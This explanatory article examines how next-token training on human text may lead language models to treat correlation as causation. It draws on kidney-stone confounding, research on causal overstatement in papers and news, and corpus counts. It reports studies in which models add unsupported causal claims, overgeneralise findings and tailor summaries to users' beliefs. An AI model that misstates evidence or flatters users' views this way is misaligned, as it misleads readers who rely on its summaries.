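# Why language models fall into correlational shortcuts: human-written training data and inherited reasoning biases

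## How predicting human text could pass on human errors

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Its developers tune those estimates on a corpus, a very large collection of books, news articles, research papers, forum threads and computer code. People wrote most of that text, and people make systematic mistakes. A common one is to treat a correlation as a cause, such as concluding that coffee lengthens life because coffee drinkers live longer. Language models sometimes make the same mistake, and they may have learned it from this text. An inherited bias is an error that a model makes because its training text contains the error or because making it helps the model predict that text.

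Language models are trained to predict human text, so there is good reason to suspect that they learn human errors from it. But a model can also make human-like errors for other reasons, so it is easy to accept this explanation too quickly.

### What training rewards

Developers train a model in stages, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model gets the opening of a document and learns to predict what follows. The resulting base model will continue a speech, a chess game or a forum argument in the style of the opening. Fine-tuning then adjusts the base model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches the model to follow requests. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give responses that human raters or automatic checks score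 highly.

The units of prediction are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a context (all the tokens so far), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, a factorisation that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out formally. Pretraining then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

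L = −E[log p(next token | context)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and E is the average over the corpus. The loss is zero for a token assigned probability 1. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a token at probability 1/2 and 4.6 for a token at 1/100, so confident misses produce a large loss.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) credits this way of scoring to Claude Shannon in 1951 and treats it as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns by copying a demonstrator, such as a human driver. A machine trained this way picks up the driver's bad turns along with the good ones, because the training signal is the same for both.

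Where is the loss lowest? Suppose that in some context the corpus continues with token x in a fraction P(x) of cases, and that the model gives x the probability q(x). The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) log q(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q)

H(P) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the corpus is, and no model can change it. KL(P ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's. It is zero when q equals P and positive otherwise. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves the same identity for whole documents. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies. The formula doesn't account for whether a sentence is true, so if writers follow a certain kind of sentence with a mistake, the lowest-loss model gives that mistake a probability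 equal to how often they made it there.

### A toy case: 70% in, 70% out

Take an invented corpus in which many passages report an association, such as lower blood pressure among people who eat breakfast. In 70% of them the writer goes on to draw a causal conclusion, and in 30% the writer does not. (The 70% is for illustration and makes no claim about how often real authors overstate.) Treat the continuation as a single choice and let q be the model's probability for the causal one:

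L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69, and one that puts 90% on the causal conclusion has a loss of 0.76. If good causal reasoning led a model to give the causal conclusion only 1%, its loss would be 3.23, more than five times the minimum, so pretraining on this corpus penalises such reasoning.

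The model's output depends on how the developer turns its probabilities into text. Sampling each continuation at its own probability reproduces the 70% rate of causal conclusions, while always taking the most likely continuation raises it to 100%. Intermediate settings fall between the two. For example, a "temperature" of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 84% here. A model can therefore overstate far more often than its human sources did without having learned anything beyond their frequencies. When a model's error rate is compared with a human one, part of the gap may come from the sampling setting.

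The best prediction also depends on context. Suppose that three quarters of the passages come from health columns, where 90% draw the causal conclusion, and one quarter from statistics textbooks, where 10% do. The overall share is still 70%. A model that can tell columns from textbooks will give the causal conclusion a probability of 90% in columns and 10% in textbooks, and its average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.33. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for recognising what kind of text it is continuing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a related case, in which some passages give true answers and others give random ones. A model that can detect which kind it is continuing reaches a lower loss than the best model that cannot.

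Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of characters. To predict a forum thread well, a model has to simulate the people in it, and later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is right, an assistant's causal reasoning should depend a good deal on whether fine-tuning has pulled its answers towards the columnist or the textbook.

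Human text can err in both directions, by wrongly asserting causation or by wrongly ruling it out. In *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025) gave students an exam question about a correlation between mood and social media use. Of the 123 who answered, only 6% drew a causal conclusion, while 31% wrongly chose the answer that a causal relationship was impossible. These results come from one question at one small college. Still, text that often repeats “correlation does not equal causation” could teach a model to deny causes as readily as health columns could teach it to assert them.

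The nearest evidence on whether real models behave like the toy one concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why minimising the loss favours calibration. If a model's favoured outputs were systematically too probable, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum has no such mismatch. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Among questions where a well-calibrated model gives the same answer in 70% of samples, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Base models came close to this when they answered directly. Instruction tuning with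 reinforcement learning broke the match, and so did step-by-step reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in text before answering.

A model can be calibrated without copying the corpus's frequencies. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that assigns equal probability to every text would also pass their test. So if 70% of human answers in the corpus make an error, a fair first guess is that a base model answering directly will make it 70% of the time, but that guess is much less reliable for the assistants most people use.

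The argument is also incomplete because the loss determines the best probabilities only for contexts that occur in the corpus. A researcher's test question usually does not occur there, so the model's answer depends on how it generalises.

### Confounding, and the kidney stones

This causal mistake usually involves a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so makes them correlate. A standard example uses data from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), by the urologist C. R. Charig and colleagues. The data cover two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery (treatment A) and a keyhole operation called percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B). Charig and colleagues counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm.

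| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

B has the higher overall success rate, but A has the higher rate for both small and large stones, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Léon Bottou's essay *Confounding* explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except for patients with very large stones. Large stones, which are harder to treat by either method, made up 75% of A's cases and 23% of B's. Stone size also affects success more than the choice of treatment does. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* reports a difference in success of 16 percentage points between small and large stones and 5 between the treatments.

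To compare the treatments fairly, one asks what would have happened if every patient had received A, or every patient B. The adjustment formula answers this by weighting each group's success rate by that group's share of all patients:

P(success | do(t)) = Σ P(success | t, g) × P(g), summing over the groups g

The notation do(t) means giving treatment t to everyone, rather than looking at those who happened to get it. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 49% had large stones.

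- Treatment A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83
- Treatment B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

The two totals have almost exactly swapped. The raw percentages were misleading because they weight each treatment's results by that treatment's own mix of patients, P(g | t), while the formula weights both by the common mix, P(g). *Causal Confirmation Measures* also replaces P(g | t) with P(g), and it too finds A better.

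The formula works only if the groups capture every confounder and the treatment does not affect them. Bottou points out that the table omits the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have influenced both the decision to operate and the result. Assigning treatments at random would have removed this concern. A loose definition of confounding can also lead to a poor choice of groups. Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes one by Steven Julious and Mark Mullee in which exposure and outcome are "strongly associated with a third variable". A shared effect of exposure and outcome would also fit that description, and adjusting for it can create a new association between them.

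A writer in the training corpus might report 83% against 78% and conclude that keyhole surgery works better. That writer has made a confounding-blind inference, moving from correlation to cause without asking whether a confounder explains the correlation. The two percentages give no information about the stones. A model trained on many such passages lowers its loss by predicting the conclusion, whether or not the passages include how the doctors chose a treatment.

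### Four explanations for the same wrong answer

Suppose a model receives the two totals and recommends treatment B. At least four different things could have happened.

- It repeated a false statement. Somewhere the corpus says that keyhole surgery beats open surgery for kidney stones, and the model reproduced the claim.
- It learned a habit of inference. Thousands of passages on other subjects compare two totals and credit the larger one to the treatment, and the model does likewise with new material.
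- It learned a shortcut from some other regularity. Perhaps "keyhole" and "less invasive" tend to occur near "better" in text, for perfectly good reasons, and the model answered from the association between the words. No writer need have reasoned badly.
- Its architecture or the test format produced the error. Perhaps the model favours whichever option the question lists last, or the question allowed only "A" or "B" when the right answer was that the totals cannot decide.

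Strictly speaking, only repetition and habit are inheritance. Word association also comes from human text, but it comes from the text's statistics and would need a different remedy.

Repetition is the easiest to test. Kalai and colleagues describe it as "garbage in, garbage out". Large corpora contain many factual errors and base models may replicate them, though later training reduces some, such as common misconceptions. Experimenters can rule out repetition by using material that no corpus contains, as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) did with nonsense words, such as "kleegs are smaller than feps". The kidney stone problem is a poor test because so many textbooks print the solution that a model could answer correctly by reciting it.

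*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. Answers to factual questions depended more on individual documents, while answers to reasoning questions drew more evenly on a broad set. A document that helped with one reasoning problem also tended to help with others that required the same procedure with different numbers. A habit of inference learned from human text should likewise draw on many documents and carry over between similar problems.

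Models can copy a pattern of human behaviour that they have only just been told about. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery paying either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount in one currency. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of runs took it in the preferred currency and refused it in the other. When taking it meant giving up half the expected value, 17% still did.

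In a second experiment, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This choice is no evidence that they liked Tenits, since anyone would take the larger sum, yet the effect was about as strong as in the first experiment. The models ignored a confounder by attributing the choice to the currency when the amount explained it.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also showed the models abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 times after one that reported hardly any, and 1.09 times with no abstract. They conclude that papers describing a bias can spread it. However, they told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying may come from following that instruction. The models also read the abstracts in the prompt,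 not in training, so the result makes it more plausible that models learn such biases in pretraining but doesn't demonstrate it.

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) starts from the same argument, that training on human text rewards a model for reproducing human biases, but its results only partly support it. The largest model resembled people slightly more than the smaller ones did. But the models reasoned correctly on some syllogisms (two-premise logic problems) that people get badly wrong, possibly because the training data included source code, which may teach stricter reasoning than prose does.

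It is harder to tell whether a model has learned a human reasoning habit or some other regularity in the text. *Language models show human-like content effects* describes this problem for belief bias, which is judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. A model might copy people's faulty judgements of such arguments, or it might give the same wrong answers because it has learned that most text says believable things, so favouring believable conclusions improves its predictions.

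Some shortcuts plainly come from text statistics. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable English and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding rule was the same. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group found that OpenAI's o1, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, did far better in many cases but still did better when the correct output was probable text. Wording can also have an effect apart from its meaning. Many models reason at length when a prompt includes the phrase "step by step". In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced that phrase with "duck duck goose" in training, and their results suggest that an instruction's effect depends partly on what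 text its words appeared with in the training data.

A model's architecture alone can produce weaknesses that resemble human ones. Nearly all current models are transformers, and most use causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. (The name has nothing to do with causal reasoning.) *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that masking biases deep networks towards the start of the input. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include other parts of the design and find mathematically that the input's influence is often U-shaped, strong at both ends and weak in the middle. People remember lists in much the same way, so a psychologist who saw only the model's answers could easily mistake this bias for something learned from people.

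A language model can make errors even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from only the previous two. When it continues "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Across this sentence and the same sentence beginning with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time.

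In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Song, Han and Goodman trace cognitive biases in models to three sources: pretraining data, architecture, and the human raters whose preferences guide later training. Biased raters also pass on human errors, through their judgements rather than through documents. Researchers can help locate where a bias enters by comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, or by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, as in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025).

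The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data and measuring how the error changes. *LECAT* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 2.1 million samples, mostly simple stories, and planted sentences about invented categories at regular intervals, for example linking "valins" with being poor. Because the words are invented, anything the model learns about valins must come from the planted sentences. The model has only 68 million parameters, so the experiment would miss any habit that forms only in large models.

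Training also involves chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked social biases in one model across ten random seeds (the arbitrary starting values of a training run), then compared 25 models that differed in their data recipe. The spread between seeds shows how large a difference between recipes must be before we should attribute it to the data.

Each explanation therefore makes predictions that an experiment can check.

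| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a false statement | The claim is in the corpus, and the error disappears with invented names | The error persists with invented names and fresh numbers |
| Learned a habit of inference | The model errs on the same items as people, in the same direction, and the error rate follows the share of training passages that make the inference | The model succeeds where people fail, or fails where they succeed; changing that share has no effect |
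| Learned a shortcut from another regularity | With the causal structure fixed, the error follows the wording or how common the words are; text free of the faulty inference still teaches it | Rewording the problem in rarer terms leaves the error rate alone |
| Architecture or test format | Reordering the options or changing the answer format moves the error; the same design errs after training on sound text | The error survives reordering, and the same design loses it when the data change |

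## Causal wording in research papers, and what readers and models make of it

A model can learn the habit of ignoring confounding from its corpus only if the corpus contains many examples of it. Research papers are a convenient place to look for examples, since each one describes how its authors collected the data and what they concluded. Causal overstatement occurs when authors write as if they had found a cause but their data show only an association.

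Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and three colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania counted causal wording in almost 200,000 social science articles. They also studied how people and language models summarised some of the abstracts. Their paper was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reprints the abstract, and the news site Silicon Canals describes the methods and results in detail.

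One of their opening examples is hormone therapy. Data from the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen treatment after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials later found the opposite, except in younger women, who did benefit.

### Overstatement in 194,631 articles

Isch and colleagues searched five databases for articles based on cross-sectional data, which are measured at a single point in time. Such data involve no random assignment and do not show which of two things came first. They excluded articles that also followed people over time or used a design that can support causal conclusions under stated assumptions. The remaining 194,631 articles had very weak grounds for causal claims, so the results do not describe social science as a whole.

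Of these articles, 46.3% used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000, then rose above 60% by 2024.

A classifier produced these figures. Experts coded some articles by hand, and the researchers checked labels from the model GPT-4o against them. They then trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on GPT-4o's labels and had it code the whole collection. Silicon Canals reports that GPT-4o's labels had high precision and lower recall. Precision is the share of flagged abstracts that really contain causal language, and recall is the share of abstracts with causal language that get a flag. Together they determine how far a count is off:

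measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

With a hypothetical precision of 95% and recall of 90%, a true rate of 49% would be measured as 46%. Isch and colleagues therefore think their figure is slightly too low.

The choice of articles, however, may have led the study to overestimate how often causal wording was unjustified. Two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the rest may have had designs that justified their causal wording.

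The rate also varies widely by field. By 2024 it was 84% in business research, 67% in economics, 55% in psychology, 53% in political science and 46% in sociology. Causal language was no less common in better-ranked journals on the whole. It appeared in 54.4% of abstracts in journals above the median rank and 43.3% of those below it, though the figure for twenty elite journals was 43.2%. One journal that forbids causal claims, the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*, still had them in 12.9% of its articles. A model that can tell a business journal from a sociology journal therefore predicts the text better if it overstates at a different rate in each, as the toy model did with health columns and textbooks.

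An article counts as overstated if it contains one overstated claim, but a language model learns from every sentence. Of the 69,580 articles with full text available, 81.8% had at least one causal passage. Isch and colleagues then took 100 articles and matched claims in the text to claims in the abstract. Only 26.8% of the matched claims were causal overstatements, and most of the others were associational or descriptive. The sample had equal numbers of articles from four kinds of abstract, so 26.8% is not an estimate for the literature, but it shows how an article can overstate once and be careful everywhere else. Of the 25 articles with purely descriptive abstracts, 11 made a causal claim in the full text. These figures don't measure how often causal statements occur in the corpora that developers use, which would need a separate count.

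### Health papers, press releases and news

Counts in health research are lower, partly because of how researchers define the error. In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) used a classifier on the abstracts of 91,933 observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, and found a causal claim in 31.7% of the conclusions. They counted hedged phrases such as "may increase" as correlational, which lowers the figure. They also excluded conclusions with neither a causal nor an associational claim; including them reduces the share to about 25%.

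After adjusting for journal, year and more than 1,400 subject terms, they found that less experienced authors and smaller teams made causal claims more often. Compared with a reference group made up mostly of papers by authors from several countries, the odds of a causal claim were about 27% lower for papers from the United States and about 39% higher for papers from Italy. Cross-sectional studies had about 29% lower odds of containing a causal claim, so researchers do adjust their wording to their evidence to some extent.

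Press officers sometimes overstate findings further. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the claims in press releases on observational health studies with those in the papers. It found that 22% of the releases presented a correlational finding as causal. Universities did this 1.5 times as often as journal publishers. The rate had fallen slightly over ten years, whereas Isch and colleagues found a steep rise in social science abstracts.

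News articles use strong causal language even more often than the papers they cover. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* reviewed health studies that people shared on social media, and found strong causal language in 20% of the papers and 44% of the media articles about them. The reviewers judged that 70% of the studies gave low or very low support for a causal conclusion. A web corpus contains both the papers and the more strongly worded articles about them.

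In *Imprecise wording in academic articles routinely overstates the validity of research findings*, Greene and Dolnicar (2024) found that 47% of the articles they examined contained at least one statement that did not match the article's research design. That share is close to the figure from Isch and colleagues, but it covers a broader error.

### Where causal wording is justified

Causal language can be justified in a study without random assignment. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for decades, and researchers concluded from observational evidence that smoking kills. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024), in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, argue that medical journals should allow causal interpretations of well-conducted observational studies when strong assumptions hold. They want authors to state the causal question and the quantity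 that would answer it, explain the design, the assumptions and how they used the data to answer it, and then consider whether a causal interpretation is tenable. In the kidney stone case, authors would have to state the assumption that stone size is the only confounder, and readers could then dispute it.

*The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology* argues that most psychologists avoid causal questions when they have no experiment, and that this harms study design and data analysis. Researchers still interpret their findings as causal effects, but implicitly, so nobody examines the assumptions.

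*Causal and associational language in observational health research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) found much of this implicit inference. Reviewers read 1,170 articles from 18 high-profile journals and rated how strongly the main sentence linking exposure to outcome implied causation. They rated the implication as strong in 18.7% of abstracts, moderate in 33.2%, weak in 34.2% and absent in 13.8%. Yet the most common linking word was "associate", which appeared in 45.7% of abstracts. In 44.5% of cases where authors recommended an action, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence did. For example, an author might write that a food is "associated with" heart disease and then advise people to eat less of it.

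The reviewers disagreed widely about individual words, and over half thought that "association" itself carried some causal meaning. Authors can therefore make causal claims that a count of causal words would miss. If health researchers often write "associated with" when they mean "causes", a model that paraphrases the first as the second has learned how they use the phrase. Its summary still overstates the evidence, but the model could make this mistake without having learned to reason badly about correlations.

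### The same abstracts for people and GPT-4.1

Isch and colleagues tested how causal wording affects readers in a study of 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Each read one of 28 abstracts from leading journals. Some read the original, which used causal language, and others read a version with the same content in strictly associational language. A further set of participants read the original with a note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causation on its own, and some of them also saw feedback, labelled "AI", on the problems of interpretation. Participants then summarised the study in their own words, and a classifier marked the summaries that made causal claims. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarised the same material.

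Silicon Canals gives these shares of summaries with causal claims:

| What they read | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Associational rewrite | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original with note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with note and "AI" feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |

Removing the causal wording cut the share of people who wrote causal summaries by about 22 percentage points. The note alone cut it by 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Half the people who read the reworded text, which made no causal claim, still wrote a causal summary.

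Some of them may have already believed the causal claim. Isch and colleagues also asked readers whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, and found no significant difference between the versions. A separate group of 218 people answered the belief questions before and after reading an abstract, and their answers barely changed. The wording seems to have affected people's descriptions of the study more than their beliefs about cause and effect.

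Participants who read the rewrite or the note were less inclined to agree that the study provided causal evidence, although on average every group still leaned towards agreeing.

An experiment on opinion polls also found that wording mattered less than prior belief. Dolan (2026), in *Republicans much more likely to think Tylenol in pregnancy is tied to autism*, reports that answers differed little whether a poll asked if Tylenol "causes" autism, "increases the risk" of it or is "linked" to it, but differed far more by political party.

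### Students who accept the claim and the confounder

Training in research does not remove the error. In *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022) tested 97 third- and fourth-year psychology students, all of whom had taken statistics. The students read that 84% of the best-paid workers had taken a second algebra course at school, and that 20 US states had responded by requiring the course for graduation. The algebra study convinced 66% of the students, and 63% thought the legislators had made a good decision.

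Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, cite the 63% as the share who accepted a causal claim from correlational evidence alone. This is slightly loose, because a student could favour more algebra for other reasons. Thirty-five percent of those who accepted the claim or the policy mentioned that basic mathematics is useful.

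Later in the same exercise, Seifert and colleagues showed the students a diagram in which being smart led both to taking algebra and to getting a better job. Of the students who had accepted the claim or the policy, 79% said the diagram made sense. So most of these students could recognise a confounder when shown one, although they had not looked for one themselves.

The exercise was also a lesson in finding alternative explanations, and it seems to have helped. The share of students who gave more than one sound reason for doubting a causal claim rose from 31% to 47%, and the gain was still there a week later. Their ratings changed more slowly. Before the lesson, 48% rated correlational studies as supporting a causal claim, and 37% still did a week after it. But every student took the lesson, so there was no comparison group, and practice with the questions could explain part of the improvement.

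Error rates vary widely across the other studies that Seifert and colleagues review. In a survey of people in restaurants, 63% drew causal conclusions from non-experimental data, just as often as they did from experiments. In an online study, 67% to 76% of adults endorsed causal claims, such as that eating breakfast more often would improve students' grades. But students in an introductory psychology class misread correlational findings as causal only 28% of the time, and 7% by the end of a term that had emphasised the distinction.

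What readers are asked matters as much as who they are. Perrin and colleagues gave 200 students four news excerpts about correlational findings and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "According to the article, watching a lot of TV causes dementia." The average was 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 6, near the midpoint. But if a journalist had written the article in causal language, agreeing would be a correct reading. Summaries by language models raise the same problem.

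### Copying a causal claim and adding one

GPT-4.1 made causal claims in 99.3% of its summaries of the original abstracts. This is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because those abstracts made causal claims and a faithful summary repeats them. The 89.8% for the rewritten abstracts is much more informative, because those abstracts contained no causal claims and GPT-4.1 added them.

Isch and colleagues warn that the two experiments address different questions, so comparing GPT-4.1's 89.8% with the human 49.6% doesn't establish that the model exaggerates a human error. Whether the model seems more or less sensitive to wording than people also depends on how the change is measured. The rewrite lowered GPT-4.1's rate by only 9.5 percentage points, against 22 for people, which suggests it is less sensitive. But its share of non-causal summaries rose about fifteenfold, from 0.7% to 10.2%, while people's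 less than doubled, which suggests the opposite. Because the model's starting rate was so close to 100%, either measure can mislead.

GPT-4.1 might have learned the human rate and then amplified it by always taking the most likely continuation, as happened in the toy corpus, but this would explain the gap on the original abstracts better than the results on the rewrites. People split almost evenly on the rewrites, so amplification would push some abstracts up and others down. GPT-4.1 could reach 89.8% this way only if about nine in ten abstracts had a small causal majority among readers, averaging no more than about 55%. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence. A better comparison would use the kinds of summary GPT-4.1 learned from, such as press releases and news stories, whose writers may overstate more often than these participants did.

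GPT-4.1's training data could also easily include the original abstracts, with their causal wording, because they came from leading journals. If the model recognised a study from the rewrite, it might simply repeat the published claim. Testing it on rewrites of invented studies would rule this out.

### What a request for caution changes

People and the model differ most clearly in the bottom half of the table. The note and feedback reduced people's causal summaries by 12 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 69, although both still saw the causal abstract. Changing the abstract's text worked better than commenting on it for people, but the reverse was true for GPT-4.1.

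Isch and colleagues followed this up by testing five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and three versions of GPT (4.1, 5.1 and 5.4). Each model summarised 100 articles under four prompts. When asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the real-world significance of the findings, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When the prompt asked for caution, causal claims fell to an average of 5.0%. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an article from the Annenberg School for Communication, the lead researchers' school, notes that some prompts produced fewer overstatements than the abstracts contained.

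It is unclear whether the request for caution reduced GPT-4.1's causal language. Silicon Canals reports that, according to the paper's main text, it did so in every model except GPT-4.1, while a figure caption mentions no exception. If the average weights the five models equally, GPT-4.1's rate under that prompt was at most 25%, because the other four models' rates cannot be below zero. Its rate in the first experiment was 99.3%, but the two figures should not be compared directly because the follow-up used a different set of articles and a new classifier.

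Because a model's rate of overstatement can drop to around 5% on request, its usual overstatement looks more like a default style than an inability to describe an association as an association. Similarly, the psychology students accepted a confounder once they saw the diagram. Lack of information is also an unlikely cause, since the models did no better with the full text of an article, which normally describes the study design, than with only the abstract.

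But the test cannot show that the models understood why caution was right. All the articles came from a collection chosen for its weak designs, so a model that hedged every finding would score perfectly. That model would be wrong about randomised trials, where a causal summary is often correct, much like the students who took a correlation to mean that causation was impossible. Adding randomised trials to the test would show whether a cautious model can tell them apart from cross-sectional studies.

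*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a response as cautious only if the response acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient, names specific obstacles such as confounding or reverse causation, and proposes further checks, such as an experiment. Replacing "raises" with "is linked to" would not be enough. The standard applies only to what a model writes, and the paper makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

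### Where the models' wording might come from

Isch and colleagues did not trace any of this behaviour to training text, though their results fit inheritance in one respect. News articles about health studies use strong causal language about twice as often as the studies themselves, and models overstate more when asked for plain language, as they would if they had learned the style of popular science. But models could also overstate because they are following the request for simplicity. Simple writing favours short verbs, and "coffee lowers stress" is easier for a thirteen-year-old than "coffee consumption is associated with lower stress".

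Later training may also contribute. The research group's web page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, reports that models can shift their summaries to suit a user's attitudes and beliefs. Human raters could teach models to do this by rewarding agreeable answers, and to overstate results by rewarding clear findings.

There is also evidence that models can exaggerate where people writing the same kind of summary do not. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined overgeneralisation, such as turning a result about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. It used 100 medical articles that people had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o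 and DeepSeek had almost five times the odds of containing them as the human summaries did. The models had evidently not taken on the habits of these careful writers. They may have learned to overgeneralise from the many less careful ones, or from something other than human summaries.

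## Counting true and false causal statements in training data

The simplest way for a model to inherit an error is to repeat a false statement from its corpus. Testing for this requires knowing how often the corpus contains the statement, but most developers do not publish their corpora. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied two models whose corpora anyone can search. OLMo was trained on Dolma, which has three trillion tokens, and BLOOM on ROOTS, which is multilingual. They counted correct and reversed causal statements in the text, asked the models about the same causes and effects, and then trained OLMo on statements they had made up.

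### Twelve to one, or nearly even

Feng and colleagues took 1,900 causal relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. They paired each relation with its reverse by swapping cause and effect. For example, the reverse of "smoking causes lung cancer" is "lung cancer causes smoking".

The strict search covered 21 phrasings, such as "A causes B" and "B is a result of A", allowing an extra word or two. A looser search matched any passage in which the cause, a causal verb and the effect appeared in that order within about 32 words.

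| Relations | Corpus | Search | Correct direction | Reversed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Dolma | Strict | 41,407 | 3,410 | 12.1 |
| ConceptNet | ROOTS | Strict | 1,176 | 131 | 9.0 |
| ConceptNet | Dolma | Loose | 6,370,077 | 5,106,210 | 1.2 |
| CauseNet | Dolma | Strict | 949,427 | 107,070 | 8.9 |
| CauseNet | ROOTS | Strict | 24,591 | 4,236 | 5.8 |
| CauseNet | Dolma | Loose | 104,455,985 | 59,299,725 | 1.8 |

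In the strict search, these relations appear in the correct causal direction 6 to 12 times as often as in reverse. The ratio is much higher for some relations. For example, Dolma has 13,652 matches for "smoking causes lung cancer" and 99 for the reverse.

The choice of relations explains part of the imbalance. Feng and colleagues kept only CauseNet relations that at least 100 web sources supported, so a web corpus was bound to contain many statements of each one.

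The looser search nearly removes the imbalance for ConceptNet, probably because it picks up many accidental matches. "Eating late affects my sleep, and the hunger is back by morning" contains "eating", "affects" and "hunger" in order, so it would count as a statement that eating causes hunger.

### What a matching phrase can be

Even a strict match doesn't necessarily assert the causal claim. "The company denied that smoking causes lung cancer" and "Who still doubts that smoking causes lung cancer?" both count as statements that smoking causes lung cancer. Few of the 99 reversed matches are likely to be sincere claims that lung cancer causes smoking. Some may come from statistics lessons about getting cause and effect backwards. Others could come from headings such as "Lung cancer causes: smoking, radon", if the search ignored punctuation, as text searches commonly do.

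One of the 21 phrasings is also reversed. The list for the correct direction includes "[cause] is impacted by [effect]", which means that the effect influences the cause. As a result, some false statements are counted as true and some true ones as false, though this probably changes the totals only slightly.

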